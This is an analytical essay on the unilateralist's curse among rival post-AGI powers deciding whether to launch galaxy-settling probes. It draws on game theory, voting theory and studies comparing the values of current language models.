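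These objections count most heavily against the convergence that Forethought thinks a nearly ideal future would need. To avoid a conflict over launching, the five powers only have to agree that waiting is better for now, and they can do so for entirely different reasons. One might want to protect an untouched galaxy, while another wants time to work out which minds to fill it with. But their agreement would last only as long as waiting served both aims. Once the long reflection ended, someone would have to decide what to do with the galaxy, and powers that differed only slightly over the best kind of mind could then make rival claims to it.

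### Treating disagreement as permanent

Forethought treats convergence as unlikely, but some researchers think AI safety should not rely on it at all. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use the term "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They propose dropping the convergence axiom and seeing what follows.

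Leibo and colleagues borrow a distinction from the blogger Scott Alexander. "Mistake theory" attributes social conflicts to errors that better reasoning could correct, while "conflict theory" attributes them to interests and values that really are opposed. The original model of the unilateralist's curse is a pure mistake theory. Leibo and colleagues lean towards conflict theory, citing research on disagreements that persist among people with more education and information. However, that research concerns human beings, so it does not show how people would respond to much more capable advisers.

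Leibo and colleagues also doubt that people would converge on questions of fact. Communities differ over whether good evidence comes from repeated experiments, logical deduction, sacred texts or the judgment of elders. In their view, these standards are cultural norms like any others. If this is right, two powers could train equally capable advisers that weigh the same evidence differently. The advisers would then have no agreed way to settle what a launch would do.

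This seems too strong for questions that people can test. Whether a probe escapes doesn't depend on anyone's standards of evidence, and a power whose standards kept leading it to build machines that failed would have reason to change them. The doubt is more troubling for a first launch to the stars, because no earlier launches would show whose standards work. Leibo and colleagues themselves still distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes that come from incompatible values.

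The researchers think societies stay together through conventions and institutions, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which do not require people to share values. People may obey a rule they dislike because they accept the process behind it, fear punishment, benefit from the system as a whole, or obey out of habit. The researchers compare society to a patchwork quilt, with institutions as the stitches. For AI, they recommend letting communities shape the systems they use and spreading authority over AI among many overlapping bodies.

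This seems less likely to work for powers that can each take an irreversible step. A court can order someone to pay for damage or stop causing it, but neither order would undo a launch. Having many independent centres of authority could make matters worse if it left more parties able to act alone. Leibo and colleagues expect the centres to monitor and sanction each other, so their proposal depends on whether those sanctions could prevent a launch.

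### Values in today's models

The powers' aims might grow more alike over time if they came to rely on advisers with similar values. Some evidence suggests that current models have similar values, even when they come from rival countries. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first had 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The second had 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. They gave each model each survey 20 times in each version of the test, and compared the answers with those of more than 1,000 Chinese and American people on the first survey and more than 5,000 on the second.

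All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned less towards American answers, but the difference was only about a tenth of the overall lean. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese also made little difference. Haslett and colleagues suspect that the models learned these values from largely English training data, the output of American models, and standard harmlessness training.

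Larger models may be more alike still. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured models' preferences between outcomes and found that these preferences were more similar among larger models. It suggests overlapping training data as a likely cause.

The models differ more on politics. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with the language used and with whether the model came from a Western country, an Arabic country, China or Russia. American models also differed clearly from one another over progressive values, and Chinese models for the domestic market differed clearly from those for an international one.

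Haslett's and Buyl's results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. A government may care a great deal about how a chatbot describes the government's opponents and very little about the chatbot's opinion of divorce. Buyl and colleagues also avoided direct questions because models' answers to such questions are inconsistent and change with the wording.

Models from one country, and even from one company, can disagree about values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile principles. They scored each response from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each principle. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the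 models diverged on more than 70,000. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's and xAI's favoured efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to be divisive, so these numbers do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues also had three models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the rules differently. Powers that shared a set of written principles might therefore still get conflicting advice about what those principles required. Conflicting interpretations would also be a problem if the powers used an AI to enforce a treaty.

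None of these models is nearly as capable as the advisers described in the argument for factual agreement, and developers have since released more capable ones. The models' similarity is also weak evidence that independent reasoning leads to shared values. If the similarity comes from common training data and from copying each other's output, it could disappear once each power trained an adviser on its own data for its own purposes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also cautions that the preferences researchers measure in a model need not guide what it does.

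A power also does not necessarily share the values of its AI adviser. A Chinese model that answers a survey like an American does not give China's government American aims. The government could ask the model how best to settle the galaxy first without asking whether to do so.

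## Sharing evidence and learning from restraint when aims differ

Two of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse correct the powers' beliefs. The powers can share their evidence, and each can treat the others' restraint as a sign that those powers have seen something worrying. Powers with different aims need these corrections as much as allies do, since they can be just as wrong about what a launch would do. But they have more reason to mislead each other and more trouble interpreting each other's actions.

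### Talk without proof

Suppose the five powers agree to average their estimates of the risk that the probes will escape control. Their honest estimates are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, which average 30%. If the power at 40% wants the galaxy left alone, it can report 90% and raise the average to 40%. If instead the power at 20% is eager to launch, it can report zero and lower the average to 26%. A power that expects the others to misreport has little reason to trust the average.

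A rival's word can still be worth something. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender whose messages cost nothing and a receiver who then makes a decision that affects both. (The proof of one of their theorems contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected without changing the result.)

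A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the standard example. To apply it to the probes, suppose power B has to decide how long to test its probes before launching them, on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 1 (a hundred years). The best test length for B is t, but only power A knows t, and B considers every value equally likely. A worries more about failure, so it always wants B to test for slightly longer, t + b, and B knows this bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the time B chooses and the time that side wanted.

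If B simply believed A, A would report t + b. B would learn to subtract b, A would add more, and exact reports would stop meaning anything. But A can credibly tell B which of a few ranges t falls in. B's best response is to choose the midpoint of that range. At the boundary t_j between two ranges, A must be equally happy to send either message, or it would send the wrong one for some values of t nearby. A's ideal at the boundary therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

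$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

which rearranges to

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

Each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If b is 0.05, or five years in a hundred, each range is 0.2 longer than the last, and three of them fit on the scale:

| A's message | True value of t | B tests for |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 0 to 0.13 | 7 years |
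| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 30 years |
| "Long" | 0.47 to 1 | 73 years |

Four ranges would not fit, because the last three would exceed the shortest by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. By the same calculation, n messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2n(n − 1)). With a bias of 0.1, only two messages are possible, and the boundary between them is at 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or more, A's messages carry no information, and B ignores them.

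The two powers in the table want almost the same thing, yet A's message "long" covers more than half the scale. This vagueness keeps A honest. If t is 0.4, A would like 45 years of testing. "Medium" gets it 30 and "long" would get it 73, which is further from what it wants, so A has no reason to exaggerate. The three messages still spare B about four-fifths of the loss it would suffer by guessing. A's bias also hurts A, whose average loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to telling the exact truth. If A were the more eager power, the pattern would reverse and its vaguest message would be the reassuring one.

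Even this much communication is not guaranteed, because there is always another stable outcome in which A says the same thing whatever it knows and B ignores what A says. The example also assumes that B knows A's bias exactly, and few powers could know a rival's bias that well.

When B can only launch or wait, it only needs to learn whether the risk is high enough to wait. Suppose A wants B to wait if the risk is above 10%, while B prefers to wait only if it is above 50%. A knows the exact risk, and B considers every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. A will warn B whenever the risk is above 10%. The average risk in those cases is 55%, so B should wait when warned, although it will sometimes give up a launch it would have chosen had it known the true risk. If B knew from the start that the risk could not exceed 80%, the average risk when A gives a warning would be 45%, and B would launch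 whatever A said, even if the true risk was 70% and both would have preferred to wait.

Reassurance from B to A works less well. If B were the one that knew the risk, it would call a launch safe whenever the risk was below 50%. The risk of the launches it called safe would average 25%, well above what A accepts.

Asking more powers may not help. *Learning from Strategic Sources* (Chen, 2023) models a decision-maker who hears from many advisers, each with one small piece of evidence, and who is more willing to go ahead than they are. Suppose the decision is whether to launch. A success is worth +5 to the decision-maker and +3 to the advisers, and a failure is worth −3 to the decision-maker and −5 to the advisers. The decision-maker then wants to launch if the chance of success is above 3/8, and the advisers only if it is above 5/8. Earlier research had found that a large group of advisers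 will report almost truthfully if such a gap is not too wide, because everyone would agree on what to do if they knew the outcome.

Chen adds a middling outcome, worth −1 to the advisers and +1 to the decision-maker. They would disagree about whether to launch even if they knew this outcome was coming. The total information that reaches the decision-maker is then limited, however many advisers there are and however small the conflict. The decision-maker sometimes makes the wrong choice even when the launch would be a clear success or a clear failure. If the conflict is moderate, even a tiny probability of the middling outcome makes a large enough group of advisers ignore their evidence altogether.

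An adviser's approval matters only when it tips the decision. A decision-maker with plenty of advice will launch as soon as the reports point to the middling outcome rather than failure. So when an adviser's approval is decisive, the outcome is probably one of those two, and the adviser opposes a launch in either case. It therefore withholds approval even if its own evidence is favorable. Letting the advisers talk to each other first can make matters worse, because in some situations the decision-maker would then ignore them entirely.

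### Evidence that rivals can check

These limits apply to claims that the receiver has to take on trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this case with models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it.

Suppose power E wants to launch and has run a test to estimate the risk of an escape. Before the test, every result from 0 to 100% was equally likely. E's rivals know that the result exists and can verify it if E shows it to them. If they treated silence as a sign of average risk, 50%, E would publish any result below 50%. Silence would then mean a result between 50% and 100%, or 75% on average, so E would also publish anything below 75%. This reasoning repeats until the rivals take silence to mean the worst possible result, and E publishes any other result.

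The size of the conflict makes no difference here. Whether E wants the launch slightly or desperately, its rivals would learn the truth as long as they know which way E wants to push them.

E's rivals also have to know that E has a result to hide. Suppose there is an even chance that E never ran the test and cannot prove that it didn't. In the stable outcome, E publishes results that show a risk below about 59% and conceals the rest, and its rivals treat silence as a 59% risk. Milgrom's later review of these models, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), discusses sellers who inform buyers selectively and what laws and regulations can do about it. One useful rule for the powers would be to register every test before running it, so that a missing result would count against whoever ran the test.

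Showing evidence can also do harm, since a sixth power might learn from test data how to build probes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that releasing information is sometimes the step in dispute. Having several sources can make the problem worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when disclosure has a downside for the discloser, each party may reveal less if it expects the others to reveal more, and an additional source can leave the receiver worse off.

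Opposed aims are sometimes an advantage. If A and E both hold the complete test records, A will want to publish whatever E would prefer to leave out, so the other powers will see the full records. The powers could also run the tests together, so that none has to rely on another's report. But rivals cannot verify an engineer's hunch, so Crawford and Sobel's limits still apply to it.

### Reasoning from being decisive

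A power that distrusts its rivals' statements may still learn from their actions. In the original model, it learns from them by judging a launch as if it were decisive.

This reasoning comes from research on juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, considered juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote to convict. Because those votes are evidence of guilt, a juror who privately leans towards innocence may vote to convict anyway. They show that unanimity can produce a high chance of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and that larger juries may convict the innocent more often.

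Some people do seem to reason this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people in a similar position. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well.

Applied to launches, the same mathematics shows how much restraint rational powers with shared values would exercise. Suppose a launch is as likely to succeed as to fail, each of n powers gets a signal that is right 75% of the time, and all of them want to launch only if success is more likely than not. In the stable solution mentioned earlier, a power with a favourable signal launches with some probability g. Any one rival then waits with probability 1 − 0.75g if the launch would succeed and 1 − 0.25g if it would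 fail. A power launches only some of the time if it is indifferent, so its odds of success when it is decisive have to be even:

$$3\left(\frac{1-0.75g}{1-0.25g}\right)^{n-1} = 1$$

The 3 represents the power's own favourable signal, and the fraction represents the restraint of one rival. Solving for g gives these results:

| Number of powers | g | Bad launch happens | Bad launch happens if all follow their signals | Good launch is missed |
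|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 76% | 14% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 99% | 18% |
| Very many | near 0 | 42% | near 100% | 19% |

The chance of a bad launch is almost the same with five powers as with very many, but the reasoning is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do it, because people only roughly resemble ideal reasoners and typically need to know or estimate how many others could act. When values differ, a power also needs to know what each of the others wants.

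### What a rival's restraint shows

Suppose B starts with even odds that the probes will work and then receives a favourable signal, which is right 75% of the time. B is now 75% confident that they will work. It then learns that a rival, C, which received its own equally reliable signal, has decided not to launch.

If C shares B's values and follows its own signal, it waits only when that signal is unfavourable. C gets an unfavourable signal 25% of the time if the probes work and 75% of the time if they don't. So when C waits, the two powers' signals cancel out, and B's confidence that the probes work falls from 75% to 50%. If C would have waited whatever its signal, B learns nothing about the probes from C's restraint, and B's confidence stays at 75%.

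If B considers these two possibilities equally likely, it should expect C to wait 62.5% of the time if the probes work (the average of 25% and 100%) and 87.5% of the time if they don't (the average of 75% and 100%). B's confidence is then

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.625}{0.75 \times 0.625 + 0.25 \times 0.875} \approx 0.68$$

or 68%.

C could wait regardless of its signal without being hostile to settlement. If it will accept at most a 10% risk of failure, it would wait even after a favourable signal, which would still leave a 25% risk. B could want exactly the same galaxy as C and still learn nothing from C's restraint, because C's greater aversion to failure would make it wait either way.

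With more rivals, it also matters whether their values differ for a common reason. Suppose B gets its favourable signal and all four of the other powers wait:

| What B believes about the four | B's confidence that the probes work |
|---|---|
| All share its values and follow their signals | 4% |
| Each has a separate 50% chance of being set on waiting | 44% |
| There is a 50% chance that all four are set on waiting, and otherwise all share its values | 70% |
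| All are set on waiting | 75% |

If the four belong to one alliance or share an ideology, the third row may be closer to the truth than the second. B would then have learned little more from four rivals than from one. (The figures also assume that powers with B's values simply follow their signals. If they were already holding back some of the time, as in the stable solution, their restraint would be weaker evidence.)

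Different values can strengthen the evidence from another power's restraint as well as weaken it. Suppose the powers' signals vary in strength, with normally distributed errors, and still point the right way 75% of the time. B's own signal has made it 75% confident, and B knows how confident C must be to launch. If C launches whenever it is at least 50% confident, its restraint again lowers B's confidence to 50%. If C needs to be 80% confident, its restraint lowers B's confidence only to 67%. But if C would launch at 20%, its restraint lowers B's confidence to 27%, because C would hold back only if its signal were very discouraging.

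Restraint is therefore evidence to the extent that B and C share values, or that B knows how their values differ. B can learn about C's values by watching what C does. In the earlier example, B gave C an even chance of being set on waiting, and C's decision to wait should raise that to 73%. A single launch by C in another case would show that it responds to evidence, at least about that kind of launch. A long record of waiting even after good test results would suggest that C doesn't respond to evidence.

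B also has to rule out other explanations for C's restraint. C may have no working probes, or it may be trying to mislead. Restraint is usually more convincing than words because C gives up any gain it would have made by launching. But a power that wanted the star systems for itself could publicly hold off for a few years, let its rivals conclude that the probes were dangerous, and then launch before they changed their minds.

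### When it matters who launches

Reasoning from the case where its choice is decisive also requires a power not to care who launches. Suppose all five powers follow their signals, and one of them, E, has a favourable signal. If E is the only launcher, it counts a success as +1 and a failure as −1. There is about an 8% chance that the other four all wait, and E's launch would then almost certainly fail, so this case contributes about −0.08 to the expected value of launching. If E cared only about the outcome for everyone, it would wait.

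Now suppose E wants some of the star systems for itself. If another power launches successfully, E gets 0.2 more by launching too. Given E's favourable signal, there is a 75% chance that another power launches and the probes work, so this possibility adds about 0.15 to the expected value of launching. If another power's probes fail, E's own launch does no further damage. Launching is now worth about +0.07 overall, so E launches.

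E recognises that launching would probably be a mistake if the others all waited, but it launches because they probably won't. Here the conflict of interest brings back the behaviour of naive powers, even though E's reasoning about the evidence is sound.

### Disagreement over values as an excuse

A power that wants to launch has a motive to believe that its rivals' restraint says nothing about the probes. Let w be the probability B gives to C's being set on waiting. With the same signals as before, B's confidence after seeing C wait is

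$$\frac{3+9w}{6+10w}$$

If B's action threshold is 35%, it needs to be 65% confident that the probes will work, and the formula gives 65% when w is 36%. Without disputing any of the evidence about the probes, B would only have to persuade itself that there was a better than one-in-three chance C would have waited anyway.

That is easy to believe about a rival and hard to disprove, since C's conduct may fit both explanations. B could guard against the temptation by writing down, before it learns C's decision, how likely it thinks C is to launch after a favourable signal. It could also ask an outsider to compare that estimate with C's record.

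C could help by announcing before the tests which results would persuade it to launch. If the tests then went well and C still waited, B would have grounds to discount C's restraint. But if C would never launch, it may have its own reason to mislead B, because it has more influence over B as long as B thinks good evidence could change C's mind.

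## Voting and delegation when votes express interests

Unlike sharing evidence and learning from restraint, voting and delegation take away each power's freedom to decide for itself whether to launch. A power that has agreed to follow a vote no longer has to interpret its rivals' conduct. But a vote corrects mistakes only if all the voters are answering the same question, and powers with different aims may instead vote for what they want.

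### Partisans in a majority vote

Suppose again that each of the five powers gets a signal about whether a launch would be good, that each signal is right 75% of the time, and that all five have the same values. If each votes as its signal suggests, the majority is right whenever at least three of the signals are:

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.90$$

A harmful launch therefore passes about 10% of the time, compared with 76% if each power acts alone on its signal.

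Now suppose that two of the five are partisans, who want star systems for themselves and vote for a launch whatever the evidence. They supply two of the three votes needed, so one mistaken vote among the other three is enough. A launch that is harmful by the values of those three passes with probability

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$$

This is exactly the chance that at least one of three naive powers would launch by mistake if each could act alone, so the vote recreates the risk of unilateral action. The vote still helps somewhat, because without it the two partisans would launch.

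If a launch needs four votes, at least two of the other three have to be mistaken, which happens with probability

$$3(0.25)^2(0.75) + 0.25^3 \approx 0.16$$

The same sums give the results for other groups:

| Partisans among the five | Votes needed | Harmful launch passes | Good launch fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Two for launching | 3 | 58% | 2% |
| Two for launching | 4 | 16% | 16% |
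| Two for launching | 5 | 2% | 58% |
| One for, one against | 3 | 16% | 16% |
| Two against launching | 3 | 2% | 58% |
| Two against launching | 4 | Never | Always |

Partisans on opposite sides cancel each other out, so the group loses only the benefit of their evidence. If they are on the same side, they bias the result, and the group can correct the bias by requiring more votes if it knows which side they favor. For example, a four-vote rule meant to offset two partisans who favor launching would block every launch if both turned out to oppose it.

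These figures assume that the three other powers vote sincerely, as their own signals suggest. Under simple majority rule with two partisans for launching, they would have reason not to. Each one's vote is decisive only if the other two vote against, which sincere voters do only after unfavourable signals. A power with a favourable signal should therefore put the chance of a good launch at 25% if its vote is decisive, and so vote against. In the stable solution, by the same reasoning as for unilateral launches, each of the three votes for a launch after about 70% of its favourable signals. A harmful launch then passes 44% of the time and a good one fails 11% of the time.

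This problem disappears if a launch needs four votes. Each of the three then decides the outcome only if the other two disagree. In that case their signals cancel out, so it does best to follow its own.

The three could also meet beforehand, hold a private vote and then all vote the same way. They are a majority of the five, so this could cut the chance of a harmful launch to 16% even under simple majority rule. But they would have to know who the partisans were, and a partisan has an incentive to pose as undecided and attend the meeting.

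### What an informed majority would want

Most powers are not partisans, and differ only in how much risk they will accept. Suppose the five have action thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and all of them know how likely the probes are to escape. The voting rule then determines whose threshold counts:

| Votes needed | A launch passes if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1 (any power may act alone) | 80% |
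| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 5% |

An informed majority would launch if the risk were 15% and wait if it were 30%. A good voting system would produce the choice an informed majority would make, even when the powers have only scattered evidence about the risk.

*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) considers a group of strategic voters who share the same aims and need k votes to act. The group makes the decision that the voter with the k-th highest signal would make if she knew her signal's rank.

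The best-known result for differences of degree is encouraging. *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) studies elections with two options, in which an uncertain fact affects every voter and each voter has some private evidence about it. The paper proves that as the electorate grows, the option that would have won if everyone had known all the evidence becomes almost certain to win.

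This happens even though the share of voters who use their evidence shrinks towards zero. If only 1% of a million voters use their evidence, and their signals are right 75% of the time, those 10,000 voters split about 7,500 to 2,500 in the right direction. The other 990,000 votes nearly cancel out in equilibrium, so this margin of 5,000 can settle the result.

The theorem needs strong conditions. According to *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023), it applies to an extremely large number of voters whose preferences cover a continuous range, and most of the results also need the uncertain fact to vary continuously. Each voter must calculate two cut-offs. Voters below the lower one always choose one option, voters above the upper one always choose the other, and only those in between follow their evidence. In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) consider this calculation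 too demanding for most people, and add that everyone must know that everyone else can and will do it.

The theorem also assumes that voters know how preferences are distributed, though not which voter holds which preference. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that when the distribution is uncertain, elections generally fail to match the result that fully informed voters would produce. A strategic voter treats a close vote as a clue to the others' evidence, but if nobody knows how many voters want a launch regardless of the evidence, a close vote may only mean that there are more of them than expected. The theorem gives little reassurance to five rival powers, because they are few and probably unsure of each other's aims.

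### Opposed camps

The powers might also want opposite things once they know the facts. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) gives the example of landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax when nobody is sure whether it will raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, and tenants want it if it lowers them. Two alliances could similarly vote on a launch without knowing which of them it would make stronger.

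Suppose there are very many voters, 60% of them in the larger alliance, and every signal is right 75% of the time. If the larger alliance's members follow their signals, 45% of all votes go to the option that is better for them and 15% go to the other. The smaller alliance can ignore its evidence and cast its whole 40% for a launch. A launch that would hurt the larger alliance then passes by 55% to 45%.

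Let α be the larger camp's share of the voters, and M the share of its votes that its best strategy sends to the right option whatever the facts are. The larger camp is safe only if

$$\alpha M > \frac{1}{2}$$

With these signals M is 75%, so the larger camp needs more than two-thirds of the voters. Less balanced signals raise this threshold. If each voter has a 75% chance of getting a signal in favour of launching when a launch would help the larger camp, and a 50% chance when it wouldn't, M is only 60% and the larger camp needs more than five-sixths of the voters.

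Deng and colleagues prove that above this limit, the informed majority gets what it wants in every outcome that no coalition would want to upset. Below the limit, some coalition would always want to upset the outcome. If the smaller camp votes as a bloc for launching, the larger camp does better by leaning against launching, and the smaller camp then does better by switching sides.

A cleverer voting system can help a little. Deng and colleagues design one that works whenever the larger camp's share exceeds

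$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where Δ is the difference in how often a given signal appears in the two cases. For the less balanced signals, Δ is 0.25 and the limit falls from 83% to 80%. For the balanced ones it stays at two-thirds. Under mild assumptions, no system that treats all voters alike can do better.

A bare majority would decide the vote if the two camps already knew which of them would gain from a launch. It would also be enough if the larger camp could pool its evidence in private and vote as a bloc, but the model does not include such meetings. The larger camp needs two-thirds only because voters are both uncertain about who would gain and opposed in their interests, and rival powers deciding on a launch may well be in the same position.

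Schoenebeck and Tao consider electorates that mix fixed partisans with people who want to follow the evidence, and they allow for evidence that misleads most voters. Suppose the usual tests make a launch look good to 90% of voters when it is good and to 60% when it is bad. If voters followed their own test results, they would approve every launch. In Schoenebeck and Tao's system, voters report their results and also predict how common each result will be. Anyone reasoning correctly from even odds would predict that between 66% and 78% of voters had seen a favourable test. If only 60% report one, fewer than predicted, the system classifies the launch as bad.

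No coalition can gain by lying in this system, provided everyone knows what share of the voters are partisans on each side. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that any system this resistant to lying requires that knowledge. Their example is a university department, where everyone knows which colleagues work in which field. Post-AGI powers would find these shares harder to learn, since partisans gain influence by claiming to be open to evidence.

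### Accurate votes and unfair results

All of these results assume that the choice of an informed majority is the right one. That is true when the voters share their values, but when they don't, the outcome can be exactly what the majority wants and still be very bad for the losers.

Suppose everyone knows that a launch would be worth +1 to three powers, −1 to the fourth and −100 to the fifth, whose survival it threatens. Under majority rule, it passes by three votes to two. The same rule would block the earlier launch that was worth +6 to E, even though E would gain more than the other four together would lose, if their values can be compared. No voter is mistaken in either case, so better evidence would not change either result.

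A supermajority rule reduces the danger that a majority will ruin a minority, but also makes it easier to block a step that would do much more good than harm. Weitzman's rule for geoengineering sets the required share of votes by weighing these two dangers, but it too does not account for how much each voter has at stake.

A power that loses a vote to peers with the same aims has reason to think it was mistaken. If the winners are rivals with other aims, the loss may only show that it is outnumbered, though it may still comply in the hope of winning next time.

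A power that loses one vote can reasonably hope to win others if alliances shift. If five powers vote on many separate questions, and each is independently equally likely to take either side, a given power will be on the winning side about 69% of the time. But if three of them always vote together, the other two will win only when they agree with the three. Even shifting alliances would do little to help the losers of a vote on who will own the galaxy, since the powers may get to decide that only once.

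### Unanimity and the status quo

Requiring every power's consent protects each of them from being ruined by the others, but it makes a group with shared values miss most of its opportunities. If five powers vote sincerely with signals that are right 75% of the time, a harmful launch passes only about once in a thousand votes, but a good one passes only 24% of the time. The group also becomes more cautious than its members. Csaszar and Eklund find that unanimity amplifies risk aversion in an organisation, because the member who likes a project least decides whether it goes ahead.

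When values differ, unanimity favours whichever power likes the default best, as in the earlier example of the treaty against launches. If the default is that nobody may launch, a power that wants an untouched galaxy can keep it untouched for ever with its single vote, without persuading the others or offering them anything. A power may therefore propose unanimity as a neutral rule because it prefers what happens when the vote fails.

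More information can make unanimous agreement harder. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) models two factions considering a project that would cost each of them c and bring a benefit of 1 to only one of them. The project can go ahead only if both agree. Neither knows which of them would benefit, but news that reveals this could arrive at any time.

Suppose two powers would each have to spend 0.3 on a joint launch, and only one of them would get the new star systems, which are worth 1. The total net gain would be 0.4. Each power will consent only if it thinks it has at least a 30% chance of getting the systems, so the launch can pass while the winner is uncertain. Once the powers learn who would win, the loser blocks the launch permanently, even though the total gain is unchanged.

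Ginzburg also finds that, in a significant range of cases, a project is more likely to pass if it costs everyone more. One faction grows less hopeful the longer it goes without news, and a higher cost makes it withdraw its support sooner. The other faction then has to agree earlier or lose the project, which leaves less time for news to prevent a deal. The factions tend to wait too long, so a deadline often makes them better off.

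Better evidence always helps in the original model of the curse, but Ginzburg's result suggests that a long reflection could make some agreements impossible by showing each power what it stood to lose. If launches needed everyone's consent, reflection might then lead to permanent waiting, which is the outcome sought by the power that wanted the galaxy left alone. But his model is an extreme case, because one faction gets the whole benefit and cannot compensate the other. A launch that benefited every power could still get everyone's consent, however much they learned about who would gain most.

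### The single decider

Letting one power decide for all, as in the tallest-decides rule, does little harm when the powers share the same values, but when their values differ, the deciding power also chooses whose values count.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. A launch is worth −2 to A, −1.5 to B, −1 to C, −0.5 to D and +0.5 to E, and each power judges its own value with a normally distributed error. Under each procedure, the chance of a launch is:

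| Who decides | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Any power may act alone | 84% | 98% |
| E alone | 69% | 98% |
| A alone | 2% | under 0.1% |
| One power chosen by lot | 25% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 6% | under 0.1% |

Making E the single decider is little better for the others than letting everyone act alone, and once the evidence is good it makes no difference. Making A the decider has the opposite effect. A lottery is fairer before the draw, because each power has the same chance of getting its way, but as the evidence improves it increasingly amounts to a one-in-five chance that E decides.

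If the powers elect a decider, they are likely to choose one with middling values. Among the five with thresholds from 5% to 80%, the power with a threshold of 20% would beat any other candidate in a two-way vote, if all were equally accurate. It would then apply roughly the standard that a majority would have applied, but with only its own evidence. The powers would also have to be right about its threshold, since a candidate that secretly accepted a risk of 80% would gain by claiming a threshold of 20%.

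The powers could instead delegate only the estimate. They might vote to allow launches if the risk is below 20%, and leave the estimate to whichever independent body can make it best. The powers would then decide the question of values themselves. But a body that wants a launch can report a risk of 19% when it believes the risk is 30%, so the powers would still need to know its aims or check its work.

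### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to take the step. These agents are often easy to identify, which is an advantage, but they also see reasons both to add voters and to remove them. Two out of three agents might approve a step that almost all of the millions it affects would reject. The vote may also tilt towards enthusiasts, because some agents who thought the step was a bad idea may never have developed the means to take it.

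When powers have different values, that tilt can reverse the result even if no one misjudges anything. Suppose ten powers could build probes, and six of them oppose launching any. The four supporters build probes, and so does one opponent, as a precaution. If a power must have built probes to vote, launching wins by four to one, but if all ten vote, it loses by six to four.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair for that nation to influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom, and excluding it might encourage others to accept the vote. But excluding E would not stop it from launching if the other four voted against a launch.

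Outsiders may lack information that the voters cannot safely give them. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues use the example of HIV experts who have discovered how to make the virus airborne and cannot explain the discovery to the public without disclosing the method. They suggest that the experts imagine what a majority would decide if it knew. This is difficult even if everyone has the same values. If values differ, the experts also have to imagine what outsiders want, and they could easily assume that outsiders want the same things they do.

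Agreement among those able to act can also be bad for everyone else. The same paper describes a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as he feels like it, without consulting the others. A note adds that if the bosses sincerely believed they were serving the common good, they would try to follow the principle of conformity, which would help keep the cartel together.

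The five powers would resemble the cartel if they agreed unanimously to divide the galaxy among themselves and prevent anyone else from building probes. Every voter would gain, and the vote would contain no error, because everyone who stood to lose would have no vote. An agreement to postpone all launches until the rest of humanity had a say would be different. The size of the majority does not distinguish the two agreements, so it is more useful to ask whether the outsiders who stand to lose from an agreement would accept it if they understood it.

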